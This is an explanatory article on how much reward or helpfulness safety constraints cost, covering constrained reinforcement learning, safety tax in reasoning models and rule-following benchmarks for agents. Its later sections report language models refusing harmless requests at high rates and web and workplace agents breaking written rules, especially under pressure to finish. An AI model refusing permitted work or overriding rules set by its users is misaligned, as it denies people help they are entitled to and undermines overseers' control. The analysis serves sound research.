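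Much of the reward lost to the constraint comes from not letting the robot choose between policies at random. The policy worth 78.71 reaches the target half the time, so using it on 60% of runs is enough to meet the requirement. If the robot uses the policy worth 168.42 on the other 40%, its expected value is at least 114.59. Allowing this mixture lowers the constraint loss by at least 35.9 points and raises the method loss by the same amount.

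The algorithm accepts its occasional random choices even if they lower the value, which helps it escape local optima. In one run on the fourth task, the value fell from 149.71 to 149.53 before rising to 168.42. The algorithm succeeded in 42 of 100 runs on this task with a random-choice rate of 0.4, the best of several rates the researchers tried. More runs got stuck at lower rates, and the policy often never settled at high rates.

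A success rate of 42% matters less if designers can repeat the search. If the runs are independent, the best of ten would have a 99.6% chance of being optimal, and one run on this task took less than a tenth of a second. In a larger problem, however, the success rate could be far lower, and designers would not have the full list of policies needed to measure it.

### A filter that is stricter than the requirement

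Makarova and Abbas set their requirement only for the initial state, but their algorithm applies the threshold λ in every state except those where success is impossible, which can be too strict. Suppose the drone in the corner example must avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.9. The filter blocks the short way because its probability of success from the corner is only 0.7. But if the drone were allowed to take it, the mission's probability of success from the initial state would still be 0.94, which meets the requirement.

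A filter of this kind can exclude the best policy. Random choices do not prevent this, because the algorithm makes them only among the actions that pass the filter. In the six-state task with the 0.3 requirement, the best policy has no chance of reaching the target from three cells. Its actions there pass the filter only if the algorithm treats the target as unreachable from those cells under every policy.

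The filter can also be too loose. Suppose the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.85, and its first move fails 10% of the time whatever it does. If it always succeeds once past that move, its overall probability of success is 0.9. A later action with a higher reward and a 0.86 probability of success passes the filter, but it lowers the overall probability to 0.9 × 0.86 ≈ 0.77. The paper's proof that every update keeps the policy within the requirement does not account for this case.

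Designers can fix both faults by recalculating the probability of success from the initial state for each proposed change and accepting the change only if that probability is still high enough. The search would then use the requirement as stated, though it could still get stuck when two actions have to change together.

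## Losses added by learning in an unknown environment

A planner that knows the probability of every outcome can calculate a route's risk before anyone flies it. A learning agent has only its own observations, and a route that has looked safe so far may still be dangerous. If the agent must respect the limit while it learns, it has to treat a route as unsafe until it has enough data to rule that out. The reward it loses through this caution is method loss. Better statistical methods can reduce this loss, but the agent can eliminate it only by collecting more data.

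### A safety margin from a confidence interval

Suppose the drone from the four-route example has a risk limit of 10%. It knows that route D takes 12 steps and has a 1% risk. It also knows that route B takes 8 steps, but not that B's risk is 10%. With full knowledge, it would always take B.

If k of n flights along B have crossed the playground, Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives an upper bound on B's risk:

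U = k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The true risk exceeds this bound with probability at most δ. For δ = 5%, the margin after n flights is 1.22/√n. After 100 flights with 10 crossings, the bound is 10% + 12.2% = 22.2%, which is too high for the drone to rely on B.

If the drone flew only along D, it would never learn more about B. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, get around this with a mixed policy. The agent follows the new policy with probability w and a policy it knows to be safe otherwise. It chooses w so that the mixture would meet the limit even if the new policy's risk were as high as U. For the drone, this means

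w = (10% − 1%) / (U − 1%).

Before the first flight along B, U is 100%, so the drone takes B on 9% of its trips. The table assumes that exactly 10% of the flights along B cross the playground.

| Flights along B (invented example) | Upper bound on B's risk | Share of trips along B | Actual risk per trip | Steps lost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 9% | 1.8% | 3.64 |
| 100 | 22.2% | 42% | 4.8% | 2.31 |
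| 1,000 | 13.9% | 70% | 7.3% | 1.20 |
| 10,000 | 11.2% | 88% | 8.9% | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 10.4% | 96% | 9.6% | 0.16 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many flights. A drone that had to commit to one route would stay on D, because B's estimated risk plus any margin exceeds 10%. Route C, with a 5% risk, would qualify after about 600 test flights.

In practice the margin has to be wider, because the agent recalculates it many times and each bound can be wrong. For 1,000 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each margin must be about 1.8 times as wide as for a single bound. Hoeffding's inequality also gives loose bounds for rare events. After 300 flights without a crossing, its upper bound on the probability of a crossing is 7.1%, while an exact calculation for yes-or-no events gives 1.0%.

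### Variation that data cannot remove

More data reduces an agent's ignorance, but not the natural variation in outcomes. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, study a learner that chooses a dose α between 0 and 1 for each patient. Both the benefit and the toxicity grow with the dose, and so does their variability. Each patient's toxicity must stay at or below a threshold τ with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A dose meets this requirement if

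g(α) × ( c + κ√(2 ln(1/δ)) ) ≤ τ,

where c is the patient's expected toxicity at full dose, κ bounds the random variation, and g converts the dose into the strength of its effect.

Suppose that g(α) = α, τ = 1, κ = 0.2 and δ = 5%, and the true value of c is 1. If c is known only to be at most 3, the learner has to start with a dose of 0.29. Once the data show that c is at most 1.2, it can raise the dose to 0.59. Even if c were known exactly, the dose could be no higher than 0.67, because the formula still allows for variation between patients. A limit on average toxicity would permit a full dose.

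Dragazis and Pacchiano prove that their learner's regret, the total reward it loses while learning, grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of patients. They measure regret against the best dose that the formula permits, which is 0.67. The formula is cautious, because a dose of 0.75 would also meet the threshold 95% of the time if the variation were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The regret therefore excludes the benefit lost by giving 0.67 instead of 0.75.

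### Safe exploration and stricter substitutes

Many exploration algorithms send an agent towards unfamiliar states and assume that it can always get back. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argue that this assumption rarely holds for physical systems. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot take off again. They call a policy safe at level δ if an agent recalled at a random moment could return to its starting point with a probability of at least δ. A safety level of 0.98 therefore allows at most a 2% risk that the agent could not return.

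Moldovan and Abbeel prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether such a policy exists. The agent needs a single return plan that works on enough of the many possible maps, because it doesn't know which one is true. They therefore replace the constraint with a stricter one that standard software can handle. The stricter constraint uses one averaged map and subtracts a penalty for every action with an uncertain outcome.

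One of their grid worlds shows how much stricter the substitute is. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. If it moves east, its way back leads through an unseen square, and one of that square's five equally likely heights would block the path, so the true probability of return is 0.8. A cliff that blocks the first attempt blocks every later one too. The averaged map instead gives each attempt a separate 0.8 chance of success, so an agent that kept trying would always get back. The penalty corrects this error by subtracting 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, or 0.4 over the average of 1.25 attempts. The substitute therefore puts the probability of return at 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and a required level of 0.7 would rule out the move east, which the original constraint allows.

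Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, also use a stricter substitute. They replace a limit on total expected harm with a limit in every state on the harm expected so far plus the harm still to come. The final policy may therefore earn less than the constrained-optimal one, and they leave the size of this loss as an open question.

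The guarantee of safety during training also slows learning. In each state, one update may shift at most s/(2c_max T²) of the probability between actions, where s is the policy's remaining slack, c_max the largest harm in one step and T the number of steps. For a run of 100 steps with a slack of 5 and a largest harm of 1, that limit is 0.025 percentage points, so replacing one action completely with another would take at least 4,000 updates.

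Other substitutes are not stricter than the original limit. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026), every violation reduces the weight of the current and all later rewards, as if the run might have ended there. The constraint then applies to a survival probability, E[e^(−λG)], where G is the total harm up to a random time and λ sets how heavily harm counts.

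With λ = 1, a total harm of 0.69 on every run gives a survival probability of 50%. A policy that causes no harm on half of its runs and enormous harm on the others has almost the same survival probability. The constraint therefore doesn't always limit average harm, as Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge. They show that it does when total harm, G, follows an exponential distribution.

### How much zero violations add to regret

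Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy their learner follows during training keeps its expected harm within the limit. They also bound how far the policy returned after T runs falls short of the best safe one. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, the bound is proportional to

(1 + Hφ) × H² |S|^(3/2) √(|A|/T), with φ = d²/(τ − γ)².

Here H is the number of steps in a run, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, τ is the harm limit, γ is the expected harm of the known safe policy, and d is the largest total harm a run can cause. The zero-violation requirement adds the term Hφ. Li and colleagues allow several rewards at once. With a single reward, the returned policy earns the average of what the main training policies earned, so those policies' total regret grows at most in proportion to √T.

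The safety term depends on the slack of the known safe policy, τ − γ. Halving the slack quadruples φ, and the learner then needs 16 times as many runs to bring the safety term back to its earlier level. The drone's slack is 9 percentage points, so φ is about 123, and with 12 steps the factor 1 + Hφ is almost 1,500. The worst-case guarantee is very loose here, since the drone in the table never loses more than 3.64 steps per trip.

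The guarantee also requires a policy that the designers already know to be safe. If they don't know exactly how safe it is, the learner has to measure how much harm the policy causes before trying anything else. Under the paper's stopping rule, a drone with 10,000 planned flights and a 5% chance of error would fly route D on more than 7,500 of them. If the designers know of no safe policy at all, Li and colleagues accept some violations at first, but the total does not keep growing as training continues.

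### Trained agents that disobey

Robots with continuous movements have too many states for such calculations, so researchers train neural networks and measure reward and harm afterwards. A Lagrangian learner adds a penalty for harm to the reward and adjusts that penalty during training. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) makes small updates, chosen so that estimated harm stays within the limit. According to *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025), Lagrangian learners tend to oscillate and break limits, while approximation errors reduce CPO's performance.

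Hazra and colleagues instead give the learner a bonus for staying below the limit. The bonus levels off, because a learner that kept getting more reward for extra caution might never reach its goal, but it still creates a safety margin. If x is the harm above the limit, the penalty is ηx when x is positive and ηα(e^(x/α) − 1) when x is negative, where η and α are settings. If avoiding each unit of harm reduces reward by λ, and η is greater than λ, the learner does best by keeping harm α ln(η/λ) below the limit. When α = 1 and η = 2λ, this margin is 0.69 units of harm. The researchers' worst-case error bound includes a term that grows with α.

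In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested an unconstrained learner (PPO), its Lagrangian version and CPO on grid worlds modelled on the trolley problem. As the agent moves towards a goal, it can change who gets hurt by pulling levers or pushing bystanders. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the agent follows a ranked list of norms, such as minimising harm to humans, and excludes the task reward.

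| Learner | Average of 14 scores | Comparisons in which it beat random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained PPO | 0.23 | 2 of 14 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.25 | 1 of 14 |
| CPO | 0.74 | 12 of 14 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 0.91 | 14 of 14 |
| Random actions | 0.45 | – |

The Lagrangian learner scored low because it broke the norms, not because it was too cautious. The scale of the harm signal may be one reason. With the paper's example setting, three ranked norms have weights of 20,200, 200 and 1, which may make the penalty hard to adjust during training. The fixed penalty's success fits the earlier result that a large enough penalty can replace a limit when the aim is to minimize harm.

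These scores don't measure how much reward an agent loses by obeying safety constraints. Random actions scored 0.955 on one task, even though an agent that moves at random is unlikely to be good at reaching a goal.

### Trained agents that fail at the task

Excessive caution is easier to see in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate signals for reward and harm. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, gave their learners neither the harm signal nor a limit. The learners had to infer what to avoid from 40 recorded runs in which a human caused no harm.

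Each table cell gives the reward and then the harm, with the standard deviation over three training runs. SAC is an unconstrained learner. VICRL estimates which constraints the human was following. SafeQIL, the paper's own method, assigns lower values to situations the human never entered.

| Task | SAC | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 27.5 ± 0.2; 49 ± 2 | 21.9 ± 1.2; 63 ± 11 | 5.3 ± 1.9; 34 ± 3 | 11.4 ± 1.6; 0 |
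| Drive in circles | 58.8 ± 0.7; 392 ± 4 | 26.3 ± 0.7; 5 ± 1 | 27.1 ± 4.1; 29 ± 8 | 24.3 ± 4.0; 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 ± 3.5; 299 ± 21 | −14.1 ± 10.8; 35 ± 23 | −3.8 ± 3.1; 70 ± 73 | 14.1 ± 5.7; 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 ± 0.0; 245 ± 29 | −9.1 ± 8.6; 56 ± 71 | −0.6 ± 0.7; 57 ± 30 | 7.5 ± 1.8; 0 |

VICRL cut harm by 88% on the button task but failed to complete it. On the circling task, ICRL, which learns an explicit constraint from the recordings, earned 14% of SAC's reward, and SAC-GAIL, which imitates the human, earned 20%. Both earned less than the learners in the table and still had a harm of about 34.

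The 14% figure is very uncertain, because ICRL's reward was 8.2 with a standard deviation of 17.1. With different settings, ICRL kept 48% of SAC's reward, but its harm was 178.

Papadopoulos and Vouros explain that a method like ICRL can become too cautious because it multiplies the estimated probabilities that each step is safe. A single unfamiliar step can therefore cause a whole run to be rated unsafe. Even without such a step, a run of 100 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe scores only 37%.

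### Why these gaps are not prices

The 86% gap in reward on the circling task may be larger or smaller than the loss caused by the safety constraint. That loss is the difference between the best reward possible without the constraint and the best possible with it, and nobody knows either value. SAC's reward is only a lower bound on the first, and each safe policy's reward is only a lower bound on the second.

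Such a comparison can be far off, as in the pushing task. The human earned a reward of 7.5 without any harm, while SAC earned 1.5 with a harm of 245. Subtracting the human's reward from SAC's would mean that banning harm raised the highest achievable reward by 6 points, which is impossible. SAC must therefore have been at least 6 points below the unconstrained optimum.

The human's results also show that much of the lost reward is method loss. On the button task, VICRL earned 33.6 points less than SAC, while the human earned only 5.4 points less and caused no harm. Even a complete ban on harm would therefore explain at most 5.4 of the 33.6 lost points, leaving at least 28.2, or 84%, to the method. By the same calculation, the method accounts for at least 16.1 of the 50.6 points ICRL lost on the circling task. Both calculations assume that the robot's sensors give it enough information to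 drive as the human did.

### Constraints that raise a learner's reward

A constraint can never raise the best achievable reward, but it can help an agent that learns badly without one. Let e_u be the reward that the unconstrained learner loses relative to the unconstrained optimum, and e_c the reward that the constrained learner loses relative to the constrained optimum. Then

reward of constrained learner − reward of unconstrained learner = e_u − e_c − price.

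The constrained learner earns more if the constraint reduces its learning loss by more than the price.

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover that explored a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it for good. They scored the rover by how much it reduced entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the terrain.

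| Risk limit | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 2% | 7,680 |
| 10% | 12,660 |
| 30% | 35,975 |
| none | 3,214 |

The rover without a limit soon got stuck in a crater, because its planner assumed that it could always get out. It could have made the same moves as the rover with the 30% limit, so the best unconstrained score is at least 35,975 if that run was typical. The unconstrained rover missed at least 91% of that best score.

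The constraint helped only because it accounted for uncertainty about the map. When Moldovan and Abbeel enforced a 2% limit on the averaged map without the penalty for uncertainty, the rover did as badly as with no limit. In randomly generated grid worlds, agents with the full constraint also explored a larger share of the map than those without it.

For optimal policies, lost reward is a convex function of the safety limit, so each further percentage point of loosening should gain no more than the one before. Across the rover's three limits, the gains instead increase, from about 620 per percentage point between 2% and 10% to about 1,170 between 10% and 30%. This does not contradict the theorem, because the rover planned with an exploration bonus instead of the final score, and under the stricter substitute constraint. Whenever its plan called for a random choice between actions, it took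 the safest one, which removed the mixing that makes the curve convex. Moldovan and Abbeel also report only one score for each limit, with no measure of spread, so chance may account for part of the pattern.

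## Safety costs in language models and language-model agents

A language model can be described in the same terms as the drone. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next piece of text, and its policy is the probability it gives to each continuation. But nobody can calculate the best policy for a model with billions of parameters, with or without a safety limit. Researchers therefore compare a model's test scores before and after safety training, or check how often an agent finishes its tasks without breaking a rule. As with the simulated robots, the differences combine the performance lost to the constraint itself with losses from training.

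### Alignment tax and safety tax

Researchers call the drop in test scores an alignment tax or a safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training),

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trace the first study of the effect to Askell and colleagues in 2021. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later found that training on human preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions.

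That survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, argues that existing studies measure different things and do not justify assuming a loss is unavoidable.

Small safety taxes are hard to measure. AIME24, a popular test of competition maths, has only 30 questions, so one more wrong answer lowers the score by 3.3 points. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a drop in performance as a tax but any improvement as zero. With noisy scores, this rule produces a tax on average even when true performance hasn't changed. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average tax would be 0.8 points.

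Developers often release only the safety-trained version of a model. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) therefore recreates the version without safety training by removing the part of the model's internal activity that produces refusals. It then compares how much safety training reduces performance in different languages. The removal may itself damage the model slightly, which would make the reduction look smaller than it is.

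### Maths scores and the price of a constraint

A limit on harmful answers does not restrict how a model does maths. A model that refused harmful requests and otherwise answered exactly as before would meet the limit and score the same on a maths test. If training can produce such a model, the limit does not require a lower maths score, and any drop is method loss, meaning that it comes from how the model was trained.

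A safety constraint makes a language model less helpful when the model cannot tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Suppose 100 people ask about the lethal dose of a medicine in identical words, and one of them intends to hurt somebody. A model that refuses that person must also refuse the other 99, however well its developers train it.

This argument depends on the assumption that a model can learn to refuse without changing anything else. Experiments with different training methods give some idea of how close a model can come to doing this.

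### Measured losses in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses from one of two datasets. Responses in DirectRefusal contain a short, fixed line of reasoning and then a refusal, while those in SafeChain contain long reasoning. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly on three maths and science tests, and the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully.

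| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, more than the 22.6 points that reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

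In these results, accuracy seems to fall faster as harmful answers become rarer. The drop from 60.4% harmful answers to 30.8% came with a loss of 0.24 points of accuracy per percentage point, and the further drop to 0.8% came with a loss of 0.79 points per percentage point. But the two models were trained on different data, and neither is known to be the best possible at its level of safety. Accuracy can also fall without any gain in safety. When Huang and colleagues trained another model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell by 8.1 points and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

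A third model, DeepSeek32B, lost only 1 point on GPQA with SafeChain, but its rate of harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's responses came from a related DeepSeek model, so Huang and colleagues suspected that a model loses less accuracy when the training text resembles its own writing. Xie and colleagues tested this idea on the smaller s1.1-7B by having it rewrite the safety examples in its own words and then training it on the result. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful requests.

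| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

The comparison is clearest for R1-ACT because rewriting left the safety score unchanged. The loss of reasoning accuracy fell from 36.7 points to 15.5, so at least 58% of the original loss came from the training text rather than the required level of safety. The improvement was larger for DirectRefusal, but the model also became slightly less safe, which may explain part of the improvement. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety examples and also reports a favourable balance between safety and reasoning.

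The way training changes the model matters too. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used DirectRefusal but replaced ordinary training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, called weight matrices. Ordinary training can change every entry of a matrix W independently, while LoRA restricts the change to

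W′ = W + (α/r) BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows and α sets the size of the change. With r = 1, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries changes through 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Earlier work had suggested that refusals depend on only a few directions inside a model, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman expected so small a change to be enough.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested three models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. LoRA made them about as safe as ordinary training did and kept their reasoning scores close to the original. Some scores dropped slightly, such as the largest model's coding scores, while the smallest model's sometimes improved. LoRA worked less well on a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason. The tests did not include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, so the safety result covers only plain harmful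 requests.

Sun and colleagues instead correct each update during training. They calculate one gradient for safety, g_s, and one for reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, they remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

For example, if the safety gradient is g_s = (3, −1) and the reasoning gradient is g_r = (0, 2), the corrected gradient is (3, 0), which still improves safety but no longer opposes the reasoning gradient. The guarantee is exact only for infinitely small updates, and the errors from real updates can add up. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

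| Model | General tests, before | General tests, after | Safety, before | Safety, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 60.8 | 94.3 |

(The paper gives the 14-billion model's earlier safety average as 65.8, but its individual scores average 60.8.)

On average, the models lost almost nothing, but some scores changed more. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. Sun and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, dropped from 86.6 to 85.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

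The comparison also favours the method because the safety training included maths and coding tasks, which could have raised the models' scores and hidden a loss caused by the safety constraints. A fairer comparison would use the original model trained on the same maths and coding tasks without the safety training.

Results differ as much between studies as between methods. Training on STAR-1 lowered the reasoning average by 17.1 points in Xie and colleagues' experiment, but it lowered the general average of Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model by only 4.0. A single figure for the safety tax would therefore be misleading. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques with a low safety tax. Its own method adds examples of well-behaved AI to a model's initial training data, and it reports only a marginal effect on general abilities.

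### Training with an explicit harm limit

Most safety training has no numerical limit on harm. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced one by treating the training of a language model as a constrained problem. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Safe RLHF asks people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. One model then learns to predict the reward r(x, y) for giving response y to prompt x, and another learns to predict the harm signal c(x, y). In the version given by *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the task is to

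maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β D(π, π_ref) subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ d.

D measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the original model π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the method replaces the limit with an adjustable penalty, λ(c − d), and updates λ together with the model. If training reached the optimum, λ would equal the marginal loss of helpfulness per unit of harm avoided.

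Since the limit applies to an average, how strict it is depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose each harmful response counts as 1, everything else counts as 0 and the limit d is 0.05. If 10% of prompts ask for something harmful, the model can comply with half of them and stay within the limit, but if 50% do, it can comply with only a tenth. A limit on scores from a learned harm model is even harder to interpret, because the scores have no natural unit.

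Training may also produce a model that does not meet the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not rule this out, and proposes a version whose models meet the limit with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against harm while the model writes its response.

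An explicit limit d would let developers estimate how much helpfulness is lost at each level of strictness, by training the same model at several values of d and comparing the helpfulness scores. If the model can mix policies, the true curve of lost helpfulness against d is convex, so a non-convex section in the estimated curve would be a sign of poor training.

### Refusals of harmless requests

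A safety-trained model may refuse a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one. The user then gets no help, so the refusal loses reward just as a wrong answer would. A maths test does not measure this loss because its questions do not look dangerous.

Sun and colleagues measured refusals on three sets of harmless requests, many of which resemble harmful ones. The table shows average results for a 7-billion-parameter model and several safety-trained versions of it.

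| Version | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| R1-ACT | 49.0% | 78.8% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR², without harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1% |

Some of these refusals are clearly unnecessary, because R1-ACT refuses more harmless requests than STAR-1 and is also less safe. If a developer sent a random 53% of requests to the last version in the table and the rest to the SafeChain version, the combination would be as safe as R1-ACT but refuse only 12.8% of harmless requests. At least 36 of R1-ACT's 49 percentage points are therefore method loss.

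The last few percentage points of safety seem to require many more refusals. Sun and colleagues trained one version of a model on examples of harmless requests so that it would recognise them. A version trained without these examples gave 2.9 percentage points more safe responses but refused 25.3 points more harmless requests. The 25.3 points are only an upper bound on the increase in refusals needed for the extra safety.

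These percentages do not apply to everyday use, because the test requests were chosen to be confusing. If 2% of a model's harmless requests were of this kind, an increase in refusals from 4.7% to 22.3% would mean refusing about an additional 0.35% of all harmless requests. The results also vary between test sets. The best SAVeR² version refused 10% of the requests in one set and 39% in another, even though some of its training examples came from the same collection as the second set.

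People may also disagree about which requests are harmless. Huang and colleagues give a request for "the f word" in Spanish as one example of a "harmful" question. They count a refusal as safe, but a language teacher might count it as a failure to help.

### Agents that must follow written rules

A language-model agent uses tools such as a browser or a company database to complete tasks. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, tested three web agents on 375 office tasks with rules such as "ask before deleting a record". They report two scores. The completion rate is the share of tasks that an agent finishes. Completion under policy counts a task only if the agent also breaks no rule:

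CuP = (1/T) Σ Cₜ · 1{no violations in task t},

where T is the number of tasks and Cₜ is 1 if the agent completes task t and 0 otherwise.

On average, the agents completed 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% without a violation, so they broke a rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed. All the agents used GPT-4o, which is now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

The 9.3-point gap is the share of tasks that the agents completed by breaking a rule. It doesn't measure how many tasks the rules prevent the best agent from completing. Two hypothetical sets of 100 tasks show the difference. In each set, the best agent could complete all 100 tasks if there were no rules.

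| Invented example | Tasks that can be completed within the rules | Tasks the agent completes | Completed without a violation | Gap | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless agent, easy rules | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Careful agent, strict rules | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 30 |

Many of the violations in ST-WebAgentBench resemble the first row. Agents often failed to ask the user for permission, although the simulated user approved every request. An agent that asked would have taken one extra step and still completed the task. A small gap between the overall completion rate and the rate without violations can also be a sign of incompetence. The weakest agent completed 12.8% of tasks overall and 10.3% without a violation, and Levy and colleagues explain that it seldom got far enough for the rules to matter.

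Completion under policy fell from 18.2% for tasks with one rule to 7.1% for tasks with five or more, while the plain completion rate barely changed. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to handle several rules at once. But a similar fall would occur if each rule simply added another chance to make a mistake. If agents comply with each rule in 75% of completed tasks, independently of the others, they would comply with all five in 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of those tasks. Completion under policy would then be about 6%.

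The size of the gap also depends on how a benchmark defines success and violations. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) studied agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes them to malicious instructions. Most successful runs broke no rule, but 71 contained an action that the rule checker rejected. In 26 of these, the user had asked for the action, so the checker may have been too strict. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) counts a violation only if the forbidden action takes effect, while *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) also counts attempts that the software blocks.

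Banerjee and colleagues tested sixteen systems, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 555 customer-service and business tasks. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems avoided everything forbidden in 91.2% of trials but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. They obeyed the prohibitions but still failed the task in 24.4% of trials, almost three times the 8.8% in which they broke a prohibition.

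The success rate was 82.1% on tasks without prohibitions. The 15.3-point difference may not be due to the prohibitions alone, because the two groups contain different tasks, and those with prohibitions may be harder for other reasons. To isolate the effect of a rule, researchers need to run the same task with and without it.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains matched versions of 97 workplace tasks. In the versions with a rule, the agent cannot fully reach its goal without breaking the rule. For example, it may be asked to make a payment that still lacks one of its two required signatures. The rule appears either in the user's instructions or in a company document that the agent has to read. A version without a rule shows whether the agent is too cautious to act even when it is allowed to.

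| Average of 12 models | Violations, rule in the instructions | Violations, rule in a document |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Run with pressure to finish | 8.5% | 43.6% |

The pressure consisted of instructions to finish the task and up to six automatic reminders whenever the agent stopped early. It increased violations, but the position of the rule mattered more. Violations were five to seven times as common when the rule was in a document. Obeying the rule makes an agent give up the same part of its goal wherever the rule is written, so that loss cannot explain the difference. Ignorance of the rule does not explain it either, since 98.3% of violations of document rules under pressure happened after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. With document rules and pressure, violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

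Lee and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent that keeps the rule falls only slightly short of its goal. A score that counts only fully completed tasks exaggerates this loss. For example, if an agent has to make twelve payments and one lacks a signature, it scores 0 instead of 1 when it makes the other eleven and reports the problem.
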